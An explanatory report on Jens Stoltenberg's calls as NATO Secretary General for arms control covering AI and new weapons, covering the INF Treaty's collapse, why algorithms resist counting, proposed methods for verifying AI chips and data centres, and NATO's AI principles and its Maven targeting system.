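# Jens Stoltenberg's calls for arms control and norms covering AI and new weapons

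## The end of the INF Treaty and what Stoltenberg said from 2019 to 2023

Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister of Norway, was Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, from 2014 to 2024. In his last five years there, he argued that arms control had to expand to cover artificial intelligence (AI), hypersonic missiles and autonomous weapon systems, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, or agreed openness about them, between states that may be adversaries. For AI, Stoltenberg mostly wanted transparency and norms rather than limits on numbers. Norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, and they need not be legally binding.

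Stoltenberg began making this argument after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The treaty was also his favourite example of successful arms control.

### What the treaty banned and how inspectors checked it

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to field the SS-20, a missile with several warheads that could reach western Europe. NATO ministers responded in 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe while seeking talks on limits. The talks faltered for years, but began to progress after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). He and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987.

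The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Neither side could possess, produce or flight-test these missiles, or keep launchers for them. Missiles fired from ships and aircraft stayed legal. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO (2019).

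Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side inspected the other's missiles to verify how many there were and where. Crews then exploded unarmed missiles and burned their stages, or cut them in half and severed the wings and tails, and the other side could send observers. For the first three years, each party could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), up to 30 resident inspectors checked the vehicles leaving each of two factories, one at Votkinsk in Russia and the other at Magna in Utah. Both parties also used satellites to monitor compliance, and the treaty forbade them to hide missiles from the satellites.

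The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired on 31 May 2001, though the treaty's ban had no end date. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) described the treaty as "vulnerable to violation" from then on. In 2013 the United States confronted Russia over a new missile.

### The quarrel over one missile

The missile was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. The United States raised it privately in May 2013, accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, and confirmed in 2017 that Russia had deployed it. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had got round the ban. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia ran such tests beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500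 kilometres. Each test was legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed, then acknowledged it and said it complied with the treaty. In January 2019 the Russian news agency TASS reported, in *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, that Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky had told foreign military attachés that the missile was a heavier version of an older one and flew at most 480 kilometres, 10 fewer than its predecessor. He said the factory loaded the fuel and troops could not add more. Russia in turn charged that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles, that American target missiles resembled banned ones, and that armed drones amounted to ground-launched cruise missiles.

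On the day the treaty ended, the allies said in a statement published by NATO that Russia bore "sole responsibility". They said it was not sustainable for the United States to keep a treaty that Russia was breaking. Three days later, in *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation Vladimir Putin*, Putin (2019) put all the blame on the United States, which he said had left on a "far-fetched pretext". He promised that Russia would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region until American ones appeared there.

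In *Four Paths to Arms Control Effectiveness*, a version of his first speech on the subject, Stoltenberg (2019) said the proposed moratorium was not a real offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. In October 2020, Putin improved the offer by suggesting that inspectors visit Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, to confirm that no 9M729s were there, in return for inspections of American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Washington later said it would discuss transparency measures, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025.

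Later evidence is very hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that the 9M729 had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in February 2026 described dozens of 9M729 strikes on Ukraine, and Ukrainian prosecutors said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Outside specialists thought the photographed debris very probably came from a 9M729, though Reuters could not confirm where or when the photographs were taken. A flight in 2025 also does not strictly prove what the missile could do in 2019.

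The claim of "sole responsibility" is broader and weaker. When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation, and the Arms Control Association notes that the announcement seemed to surprise the NATO allies. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that neighbours such as China could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. Both parties therefore had reasons to resent a ban that did not bind China.

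### NATO's part in treaties it does not sign

NATO was never a party to the INF Treaty. According to NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* (2026), the alliance is not party to any arms control treaty; its member states sign them, or the United States signs alone. NATO's role is to coordinate. Stoltenberg recalled in 2021 that during the INF talks, American negotiators consulted the allies in Brussels on their way to meet the Soviets and again on the way back. The policy behind this goes back to the Harmel Report of 1967, which tasked the alliance with deterring attack and, on that basis, seeking better relations with the East through dialogue.

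This limited what a Secretary General could deliver. In 2019, a member of his Brussels audience objected that NATO was not a player in arms control and asked whether he had a timetable. Stoltenberg agreed that NATO was not a signatory, described its role as a platform, and gave no dates. In his speeches, he appealed to governments, including those of NATO members, to negotiate.

### The four speeches

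Stoltenberg gave the first of these four speeches at a public conference in Brussels and the other three at NATO's annual conference on arms control and weapons of mass destruction, which a different country hosts each time. Two agreements recur in the speeches. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Vienna Document provides for inspections of military activities and exercises in Europe.

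| Speech | Main demands | His words on new technology | Times the prepared text names AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 23 October 2019 | Preserve the NPT; adapt nuclear arms control; modernise the Vienna Document; develop rules for new technologies | "we need to consider how to develop new rules and standards for emerging technologies" | 1 |
| Conference organised by Romania, 10 November 2020 | Preserve the NPT; preserve US-Russian limits; build a global nuclear regime | None | 0 |
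| Copenhagen, 6 September 2021 | Preserve the NPT; strengthen and modernise arms control; respond together to violations | "we need to consider how to develop new rules and standards for these technologies" | 1 |
| Washington, 18 April 2023 | Bolster existing treaties; find a new approach to new technologies; rethink arms control for the longer term and engage China | "The rapid spread of new, disruptive technologies demands an entirely new approach." | 3 |

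The last of Stoltenberg's four proposals in Brussels concerned new technology. The term "artificial intelligence" appears once in NATO's transcript, in a list with cyber, drones and biotechnology of things that "can all be weaponised". The printed adaptation omits the list and so does not name AI, but it keeps the remark that nobody can count algorithms like warheads. Stoltenberg also announced two pieces of work already under way at NATO, neither of which dealt with AI as a weapon. One was on how allies could help verify disarmament, partly with new technology. The other was on the spread of missiles, including hypersonic glide vehicles, which carry warheads and, after release from a rocket, glide and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

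Stoltenberg's 2020 speech, in NATO's text, no longer covers the subject and deals only with nuclear weapons. The most likely reason is that he gave priority to New START, the 2010 treaty limiting the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was the last limit on the two largest arsenals and was months from expiry.

By the time of the Copenhagen conference, Washington and Moscow had extended New START for five years. Stoltenberg raised AI again there, in four sentences under the second of three goals. His proposal had barely changed since 2019, except that "emerging technologies" had become "emerging and disruptive technologies", NATO's collective name for new technologies with military effects. In answers to questions, which NATO also transcribed, he said that governments before the First World War had underestimated how the Industrial Revolution would change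 warfare, and that he feared the same mistake over AI. He also said that NATO had to keep its technological edge, and described DIANA, a new body to support technology development among the allies. He did not explain how an alliance set on keeping that edge would persuade others to accept restraint.

Stoltenberg gave the Washington speech in 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its part in New START. Most of it concerned Russia and nuclear arsenals, as before, but technology now had its own passage, between those on the short-term repair of old treaties and the longer-term rethinking of arms control. In October 2021 the allies had adopted an AI strategy with six Principles of Responsible Use, which he presented as the start of a universal "gold standard", according to NATO's transcript. He cited British work at the United Nations on norms against threats in space as another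 example. The strategy gave him a text to show governments, which he had asked in 2019 to "consider" rules, though only the allies had agreed to it.

### 2022, 2024 and after

Stoltenberg had no annual conference to address in 2022. Army Technology counts the Copenhagen meeting as the 17th, and the Warsaw meeting in October 2024 was the 19th, so the Washington meeting was the only one between them. Stoltenberg left NATO the same month as the Warsaw meeting, for which NATO (2024) announced Javier Colomina, a NATO official, and Robert Kupiecki, Poland's deputy foreign minister, as the opening speakers.

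He does not appear to have returned to AI and arms control in public since. His memoir, *On My Watch* (2025), concentrates on Trump, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, according to *Whither dialogue?* (Pesu, 2025), a scholarly review that mentions neither AI nor arms control. The closest topic to arms control in accounts of the book is troop deployments. Euromaidan Press' *Stoltenberg offered Russia NATO troop withdrawals from the Baltic region* reports that in autumn 2021 he told the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, that NATO and Russia could discuss Moscow's demand for allied forces to return to their pre-1997 positions, although he knew that Poland and the Baltic states were opposed. He still favoured talking to Russia when he presented the book in 2025, diplo.news reported.

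His successor, Mark Rutte, did discuss AI at the annual conference in March 2026. He acknowledged risks but mainly recommended using AI to help with transparency and verification (NATO, 2026). Stoltenberg had also proposed using new technologies for this purpose in 2019.

### His case for arms control, and his test for it

Stoltenberg argued that arms control is in a state's own interest, whatever the weapon. In Copenhagen he complained that press coverage made it sound like something governments do "to be kind or nice". He said governments are safer, and can deter an attack with fewer weapons, when agreements bind both sides. In Brussels he added that an arms race is extremely expensive even if it never leads to war.

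Stoltenberg said in Washington that arms control agreements "are not made between friends" and that some of the most successful came when tension was high. He drew his examples from the Cold War. In 2019 he argued that if Leonid Brezhnev could take a rational approach, so could the present Russian government. He also said that if anyone had told him in 1986 that a ban on all intermediate-range missiles was coming, he would have called it impossible.

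The Cold War record supports Stoltenberg's argument less than he suggested. Juri Rescheto, a Deutsche Welle correspondent, pointed out in Brussels that the INF Treaty came about only under pressure from American missiles in Europe. It also took a new Soviet leader to get the talks moving. High tension did not prevent an agreement, but the agreement depended on Washington having missiles to trade away and Moscow having a leader who wanted the trade.

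In 2021 Stoltenberg treated the extension of New START as proof that Washington and Moscow could still agree when relations were bad. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and NATO could note only that the United States intended to replace it with a new framework. Stoltenberg had been cautious about timing, though, saying in 2019 that he could not tell whether success would take one year or ten.

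In 2020 Stoltenberg said that nuclear arms control and disarmament had to be "balanced, reciprocal and verifiable", meaning that reductions should leave neither side exposed, each side should give something up because the other does, and each should be able to check that the other has done so. He used this test mainly to reject proposals. He rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them outright, because it had no mechanism for balanced reductions or verification and no nuclear-armed state had signed it. He rejected Putin's moratorium because Russia had not verifiably destroyed the missiles it already had. Stoltenberg (2021), in *Svar på replik*, a reply in a Nordic Council debate, repeated this view in Norwegian, saying that NATO believed in mutual rather than unilateral disarmament and that any agreement needed very strong verification.

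It is not clear that his own proposals for AI would be balanced and verifiable. He came close to admitting this in Copenhagen, where he said that agreement had been relatively easy when arms control meant counting warheads, but that nobody had yet developed the tools to decide what would be balanced and verifiable for algorithms and AI. He did not suggest a method, but he was "absolutely certain" that it could be done with technical experts and political will, as it had been for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

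## Why algorithms cannot be counted like warheads

In 2019 Stoltenberg explained why he treated AI differently, saying, "Of course, we cannot count algorithms as we do warheads." In 2023 he extended the point to whole AI systems, according to NATO's transcript. He argued that earlier treaties limited objects that inspectors could count, and that AI has no such unit. Stability therefore has to come from openness about what each side is doing and new ways of checking it.

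In his 2019 speech, he asked for "transparency and predictability" in place of counting, for example through norms. In his 2023 speech, he also asked for confidence-building, verification and compliance "for a new era". Verification is much more demanding than transparency because an inspector needs a definite rule to check.

### What older treaties counted

Counting warheads under New START took a lot of work, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Each side declared how many warheads sat on each missile and gave every missile a unique identifier. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the shells to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them.

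Part of the count was a convention. The treaty's negotiators had no natural unit for heavy bombers, so they agreed to count each one as a single warhead, even though it can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. Both sides normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on board to count.

Numerical limits are also more typical of the American-Russian nuclear treaties than of arms control in general. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons without setting any. States have also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that ban has held up well. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight.

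A numerical ceiling on algorithms is pointless if nobody can count them. States could still go beyond transparency and norms by banning particular uses of AI, as they banned blinding lasers, though it would be difficult to check that everyone was complying.

### Why AI has no such unit

An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, which its owner can copy quickly and at almost no cost. The same model could run on one drone or on ten thousand. A state could also merge five programs into one without changing what its weapons do, so a rival would learn very little from counting the programs.

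Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, attribute the difference between warheads and algorithms to measurement. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons each missile gave off, and other trained experts could check the result. No comparable measurement exists for detecting the harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

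Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Their position is close to Stoltenberg's.

### A glide vehicle, a drone and a targeting system

In 2019 Stoltenberg listed hypersonic glide vehicles, drones, autonomous weapons and AI together. They differ a lot in what a treaty would limit, whether the other side could see it, and whether a breach could be detected.

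A hypersonic glide vehicle is much more like a warhead than like an algorithm. Russia's Avangard sits on an SS-19 booster and has a range of over 6,000 kilometres, according to Dahlgren's *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*. New START already limited long-range missiles and their warheads. In November 2019, a month after Stoltenberg's Brussels speech, Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors under the treaty, according to Air Force Times' *Russia shows hypersonic weapon to US inspectors* (2019). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told TASS that New START required Russia to do so. Inspectors counting warheads would have had a fair chance of finding undeclared ones. New START did not cover glide vehicles on shorter-range missiles, but a new treaty could cover them in the same way.

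Limits are harder to verify for an armed drone whose autonomy depends on software. Governments could agree to limit the number of drones, but that would not limit their autonomy. A rule on autonomy might require a person to approve each attack. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and explosive, but the software in only one of them may require that approval. Neither a satellite nor an inspector walking round them could tell them apart. An inspector with access to the software might, but the owner could install a different version the next day. A breach might show in combat if a drone kept choosing targets after jamming had cut its radio link, but an observer could mistake a target programmed in advance for one the drone had selected.

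When crews destroyed an INF Treaty missile in front of observers, a factory had to build any replacement. Deleting a program from a drone in front of inspectors proves almost nothing, because the owner may have kept a copy and could reinstall it without changing how the drone looks.

Physical weapons can be hard to verify too. Washington and Moscow argued for years over the range of the 9M729 missile, which nobody could determine by looking at it, but American intelligence could at least follow its flight tests. Almost everything worth limiting in a drone's software is hidden from visual inspection, and a test flight may reveal little about who or what chose the target.

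The hardest case is an AI system that recommends targets, since it need not be attached to a weapon and so there is no sensible number to limit. A treaty could restrict only how armed forces use the system, for example by requiring staff to check each recommendation against recent intelligence. Wan and colleagues call military AI "comparatively invisible" and point out that a military can repurpose a model built for logistics or surveillance.

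Wan and colleagues give the example of Maven, a system made by Palantir and used by the Pentagon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues say the likely cause was that Maven had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The destruction of the school was plain to see, but the software's role was still in dispute months later. A state trying to enforce a rule on human checking would have this problem with every suspicious strike, usually with less evidence.

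Stoltenberg's counting argument therefore works well for targeting systems and for the software in drones. It does not work for glide vehicles.

### The rules that already applied

In Brussels Stoltenberg also said of the technologies on his list that "in general, their military use is not constrained by international rules and regulations", which was wrong if taken literally.

The laws of war apply to new weapons as well as old ones. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, whether a person or a computer suggested it. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this duty to software and argues that states should repeat the review when an update or retraining changes how a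 system behaves, because the system in use is no longer the one they reviewed.

Stoltenberg's list also included biotechnology, although the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force since 1975. In 2023 he called the convention one of the "key pillars" of arms control. And New START covered the Avangard, the best-known glide vehicle of the time.

His claim holds up much better in a narrower form, that few rules both dealt specifically with these technologies and let rivals check compliance. States review their own weapons, and the protocol assigns no outside body to check the results. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a proposal for one in 2001. New START did not cover Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile or its Poseidon underwater vehicle, according to PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START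 Treaty are immaterial*.

Some of the gaps have since grown. New START's expiry in February 2026 left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The Avangard was a good counterexample to Stoltenberg's claim in 2019, but it no longer is. The 2026 NPT review conference failed to address the links between AI and nuclear weapons (Arms Control Today, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). A UN draft on autonomous weapons calls for human control and a "responsible chain of command" (Human Rights Watch, 2026), but it is not yet law.

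### The comparison with 1914

Stoltenberg compared AI with industrial warfare, which governments had underestimated before 1914. He argued that governments should understand AI's dangers before they had to test the technology "for real".

He was right that the destruction far exceeded what most governments expected, but some people had seen the danger and tried to limit it. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* traces interest in limiting weapons back at least to 1859, when the founder of the Red Cross saw some 40,000 soldiers dead or dying after the battle of Solferino. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, not to drop explosives from balloons.

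In April 1915 German troops got round the 1899 ban on gas shells by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and both sides later used gas shells as well. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) cites gas as a weapon that states used first and tried to ban after the war, and it warns that controls on AI are lagging in the same way. The paper leaves out the 1899 agreement, which makes the example more worrying for Stoltenberg because it shows that a rule failed even though governments had foreseen the weapon and written the rule in advance.

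The older rules kept some of their force, though. When France bombed factories in Ludwigshafen in May 1915, it defended the risk to workers and civilians by saying that the factories made asphyxiating gas (ICRC 2019). Governments still felt they had to justify themselves. For AI, 1914 is therefore a better warning about weak rules than about a lack of foresight.

### Counting chips instead of algorithms

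Stoltenberg said in 2021 that the tools for setting verifiable limits on AI did not yet exist. Researchers have since looked for something in AI that inspectors could count, and most have settled on chips. Companies need thousands of specialised chips to train the largest models, and a few manufacturers make nearly all of these chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find frontier AI chips. It describes how the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million such chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building.

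This supports another point Stoltenberg made in 2019, that new technology could make verification more effective and "less intrusive". His example was commercial satellite imagery, which outsiders already used to follow North Korean missile tests. Such imagery now helps researchers find data centres.

Satellites detect large buildings more easily than small ones. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 or even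 100,000 chips.

Finding a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways to check, using built-in chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The table below draws mainly on that paper and on work by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it could detect | What it misses | Would it reach a small military system? |
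|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Most smaller sites, some hidden ones, and what the chips are doing | No |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new AI chips go | Chips sold before tracking began, and consumer chips | Only if the system uses a tracked chip |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip is computing | Tampering, until designers solve hard security problems | Possibly, if a weapon contains such a chip |
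| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not match the declared work | Work on chips that nobody has declared | Unlikely, since the taps are designed for data centres |
| Power meters and other sensors | Large amounts of undeclared computing | Small jobs that fall within the margin of error | No |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any breach that people know about | Breaches by a few loyal people | Sometimes |

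*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. The paper does not address whether the declared work is allowed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips, so that operators could run existing models but not train large new ones.

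In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most other verification methods need years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort.

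One reason is secrecy. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. New START inspectors could count warheads under covers, but it is much harder to show a rival how a drone picks its targets without also revealing how to fool the drone.

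The other reason is that military AI can be small. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise expects inspectors to know about large clusters but perhaps not about small secret ones. A drone needs far less computing power than even a small cluster because it only has to run a finished model. Inspectors could more easily reach a targeting system in a large, declared data centre. They might one day confirm which model it used, but not whether an officer thought properly before approving a strike.

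A few researchers have studied how to verify the weapon itself. CSET's *AI Verification* examines how to check whether a military drone or similar machine contains AI, and which functions the AI could control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a tamper-resistant chip inside a drone could confirm the limits its makers programmed into the drone, but describes it as difficult to prove that the chip is really part of the system. The owner could also stop the checks at any moment, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), although the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate.

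A more modest idea is to have buyers do the checking. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), which uses African countries as its example, argues that governments and regional bodies can test suppliers' claims about AI-enabled weapons when buying them. This could work even for a small drone, because the buyer, unlike a rival government, has the drone and can refuse to pay for it.

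## Norms of responsible use in place of numerical limits

Because algorithms cannot be counted, Stoltenberg wanted governments to agree on how to use them. He spoke of norms, standards, principles and rules almost interchangeably, although they commit governments to very different things.

A government that ignores a norm risks little more than criticism. A technical standard is a specification, such as a data format that lets one country's radar feed another's missile battery, or a test that software must pass before anyone uses it. In a political declaration, governments make a public promise that creates no legal duty. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, even if it doesn't provide for inspectors.

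Stoltenberg did not propose a treaty on AI. The AI principles that NATO adopted in 2021 are closest to a political declaration, and he hoped they would become a norm that countries outside the alliance would also follow.

### From "common principles" to a "gold standard"

The idea came from Stoltenberg's plans for modernising NATO more than from his arms control speeches. In October 2020, a month before the arms control speech that left out AI, he told the GLOBSEC security conference that he would make proposals to "develop common principles and standards for new technologies". Immediately before this, according to NATO's transcript, he had promised proposals to maintain the alliance's technological edge. He did not suggest that Russia or China might adopt the principles.

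In February 2021, Stoltenberg used "standards" mainly in the technical sense. He wanted allied aircraft, tanks and drones to be able to communicate, Defense News reported, and he added that NATO could be "the platform to address ethical aspects of these technologies". In a separate use of the term that day, he proposed that NATO set the "gold standard" for cutting military emissions (Stoltenberg, 2021, *Press conference*).

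Stoltenberg's deputy, Mircea Geoană, described the purpose of common rules more bluntly in March 2021, when he said NATO should make sure that "global rules and norms are shaped by our values" and not by those who wanted to undermine them (NATO, 2021).

Allied defence ministers agreed the AI strategy that October. Stoltenberg (2021), in a second *Press conference*, said it would "set standards for responsible use of artificial intelligence". By April 2023, according to NATO's transcript, he was calling its principles the start of a "shared, universal gold standard", and he told a Danish diplomat that the next step was to discuss them with China and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road". He now wanted the principles to apply worldwide, but they were still the ones the allies had written for themselves.

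### What the allies adopted

The strategy's six Principles of Responsible Use cover every kind of military AI, from logistics to weapons. The table paraphrases NATO's published text.

| Principle | What the allies promised |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To develop and use AI within national and international law, including the laws of war |
| Responsibility and accountability | To apply judgement and care, and to keep a human being clearly responsible |
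| Explainability and traceability | To make AI understandable enough for its purpose, and its sources and procedures open to review |
| Reliability | To define what each system is for, and to test its safety, security and robustness in that use for as long as it is in service |
| Governability | To use AI as intended, watch for unintended effects, and be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
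| Bias mitigation | To take active steps to reduce unintended bias in AI systems and their data |

The first principle repeats what the law already required. The others go somewhat further, especially on testing and on being able to switch a system off. None of them bans a weapon or a use of AI. Under the principles, levels of judgement and human-machine interaction should be "appropriate" and systems should be "appropriately" understandable, but each ally decides what is appropriate.

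In a 2022 plan, NATO applied the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. One passage, on lethal autonomous weapons, aligns NATO with guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they discuss rules for such weapons. Those principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to all weapons and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue. The plan does not require a person to approve each attack, but it calls for regular exercises to help allied forces deploy autonomous systems "at scale".

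NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 responded mainly to generative AI and kept the six principles. It added the aim of "shaping norms and standards" for military AI, and said NATO would work with partners, international organisations, and allied industry and academia. The list does not include rivals, although Stoltenberg had named China as the next step a year earlier.

### Who applies them, and what happens if an ally does not

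NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person to it. Under the board's founding document, people who run AI projects inside NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves. National armed forces, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, "may choose" to use the board's toolkits. Under the same document, the board must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

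The board was mainly meant to produce a certification standard that would turn the principles into concrete checks. Work began in February 2023 and NATO expected to finish by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have published the result. In *Encoded Bias*, an opinion piece for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid still described the certification framework as under development in 2026 and found no overarching NATO standard for monitoring whether anyone was reducing bias. According to McDermid, a 2026 paper from NATO's research organisation did propose a way to assess AI systems against the principles. But because reducing bias can make a model less accurate, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

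The principles are more binding when funding depends on them. At the October 2021 meeting where they approved the AI strategy, allies also signed the agreement creating the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. Under the fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), staff assess a company against the principles before investing and review its compliance every year. The fund can refuse to invest in a start-up that falls short, but NATO has no comparable leverage over member states.

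The United States showed in January 2026 how much discretion such norms leave to governments. In a memo published by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

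NATO's principles are not a statute, and the memo does not mention them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the memo does not mention ethical use either, though it does not explicitly withdraw the department's older preference for human control.

It would be hard to prove that the United States has broken its promise to the allies. Hegseth still requires AI use to be lawful, and Washington could argue that its testing remains appropriate. But the alliance's most powerful member has plainly put speed first, and neither the 2021 strategy nor the board's founding document gives NATO a procedure for objecting. The United States and Britain can both say they follow the same six principles, but Britain has taken a different course. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports publicly on the ministry's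 responsible AI work as part of a transparency commitment.

### The principles and NATO's own targeting system

NATO now uses Maven, the Palantir system whose American version was in dispute after the strike on the school in Minab. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency, lists targeting among the system's functions and reports that NATO bought it six months after stating the requirement. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security accreditors have cleared it for real missions as well as exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that it has more than 10,000 users.

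Suppose Maven recommends a strike on a clinic because an old record lists the building as a barracks. Under the principles, an officer may not accept the recommendation without verifying the target, since the law requires feasible checks on any target. Someone must be able to trace which record the system relied on, which outsiders could not establish after Minab. NATO must also have tested the system for this use and be able to switch it off.

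NATO's principles require a human to be responsible but do not specify which person. It could be the officer who approved the strike, the analyst who never updated the record, or the commander who demanded more targets per day. In the American version, recommendations pass through the chain of command for approval, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper by the think tank cep. Investigators can therefore identify who approved a recommendation, but learn little about how carefully anyone checked it. The principles also set no maximum error rate, no age limit for data and no minimum time for checking a target, and they do not require NATO to show the trace to anyone outside the alliance.

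Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, told AFCEA that machines on a future battlefield must communicate directly with one another. Lubecke said "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the outcome. An officer who checks every target by hand and one who steps in only when something goes wrong could both claim "appropriate human-machine interaction".

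Lubecke also described a much more precise restriction. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image so that it never appears in Maven's targeting workflows, which prevents users from breaking the rule by accident. The rule enforces the supplier's conditions but does not protect people near a target. NATO could presumably write similar rules to block targets whose records are too old, but it would first have to agree on a maximum age.

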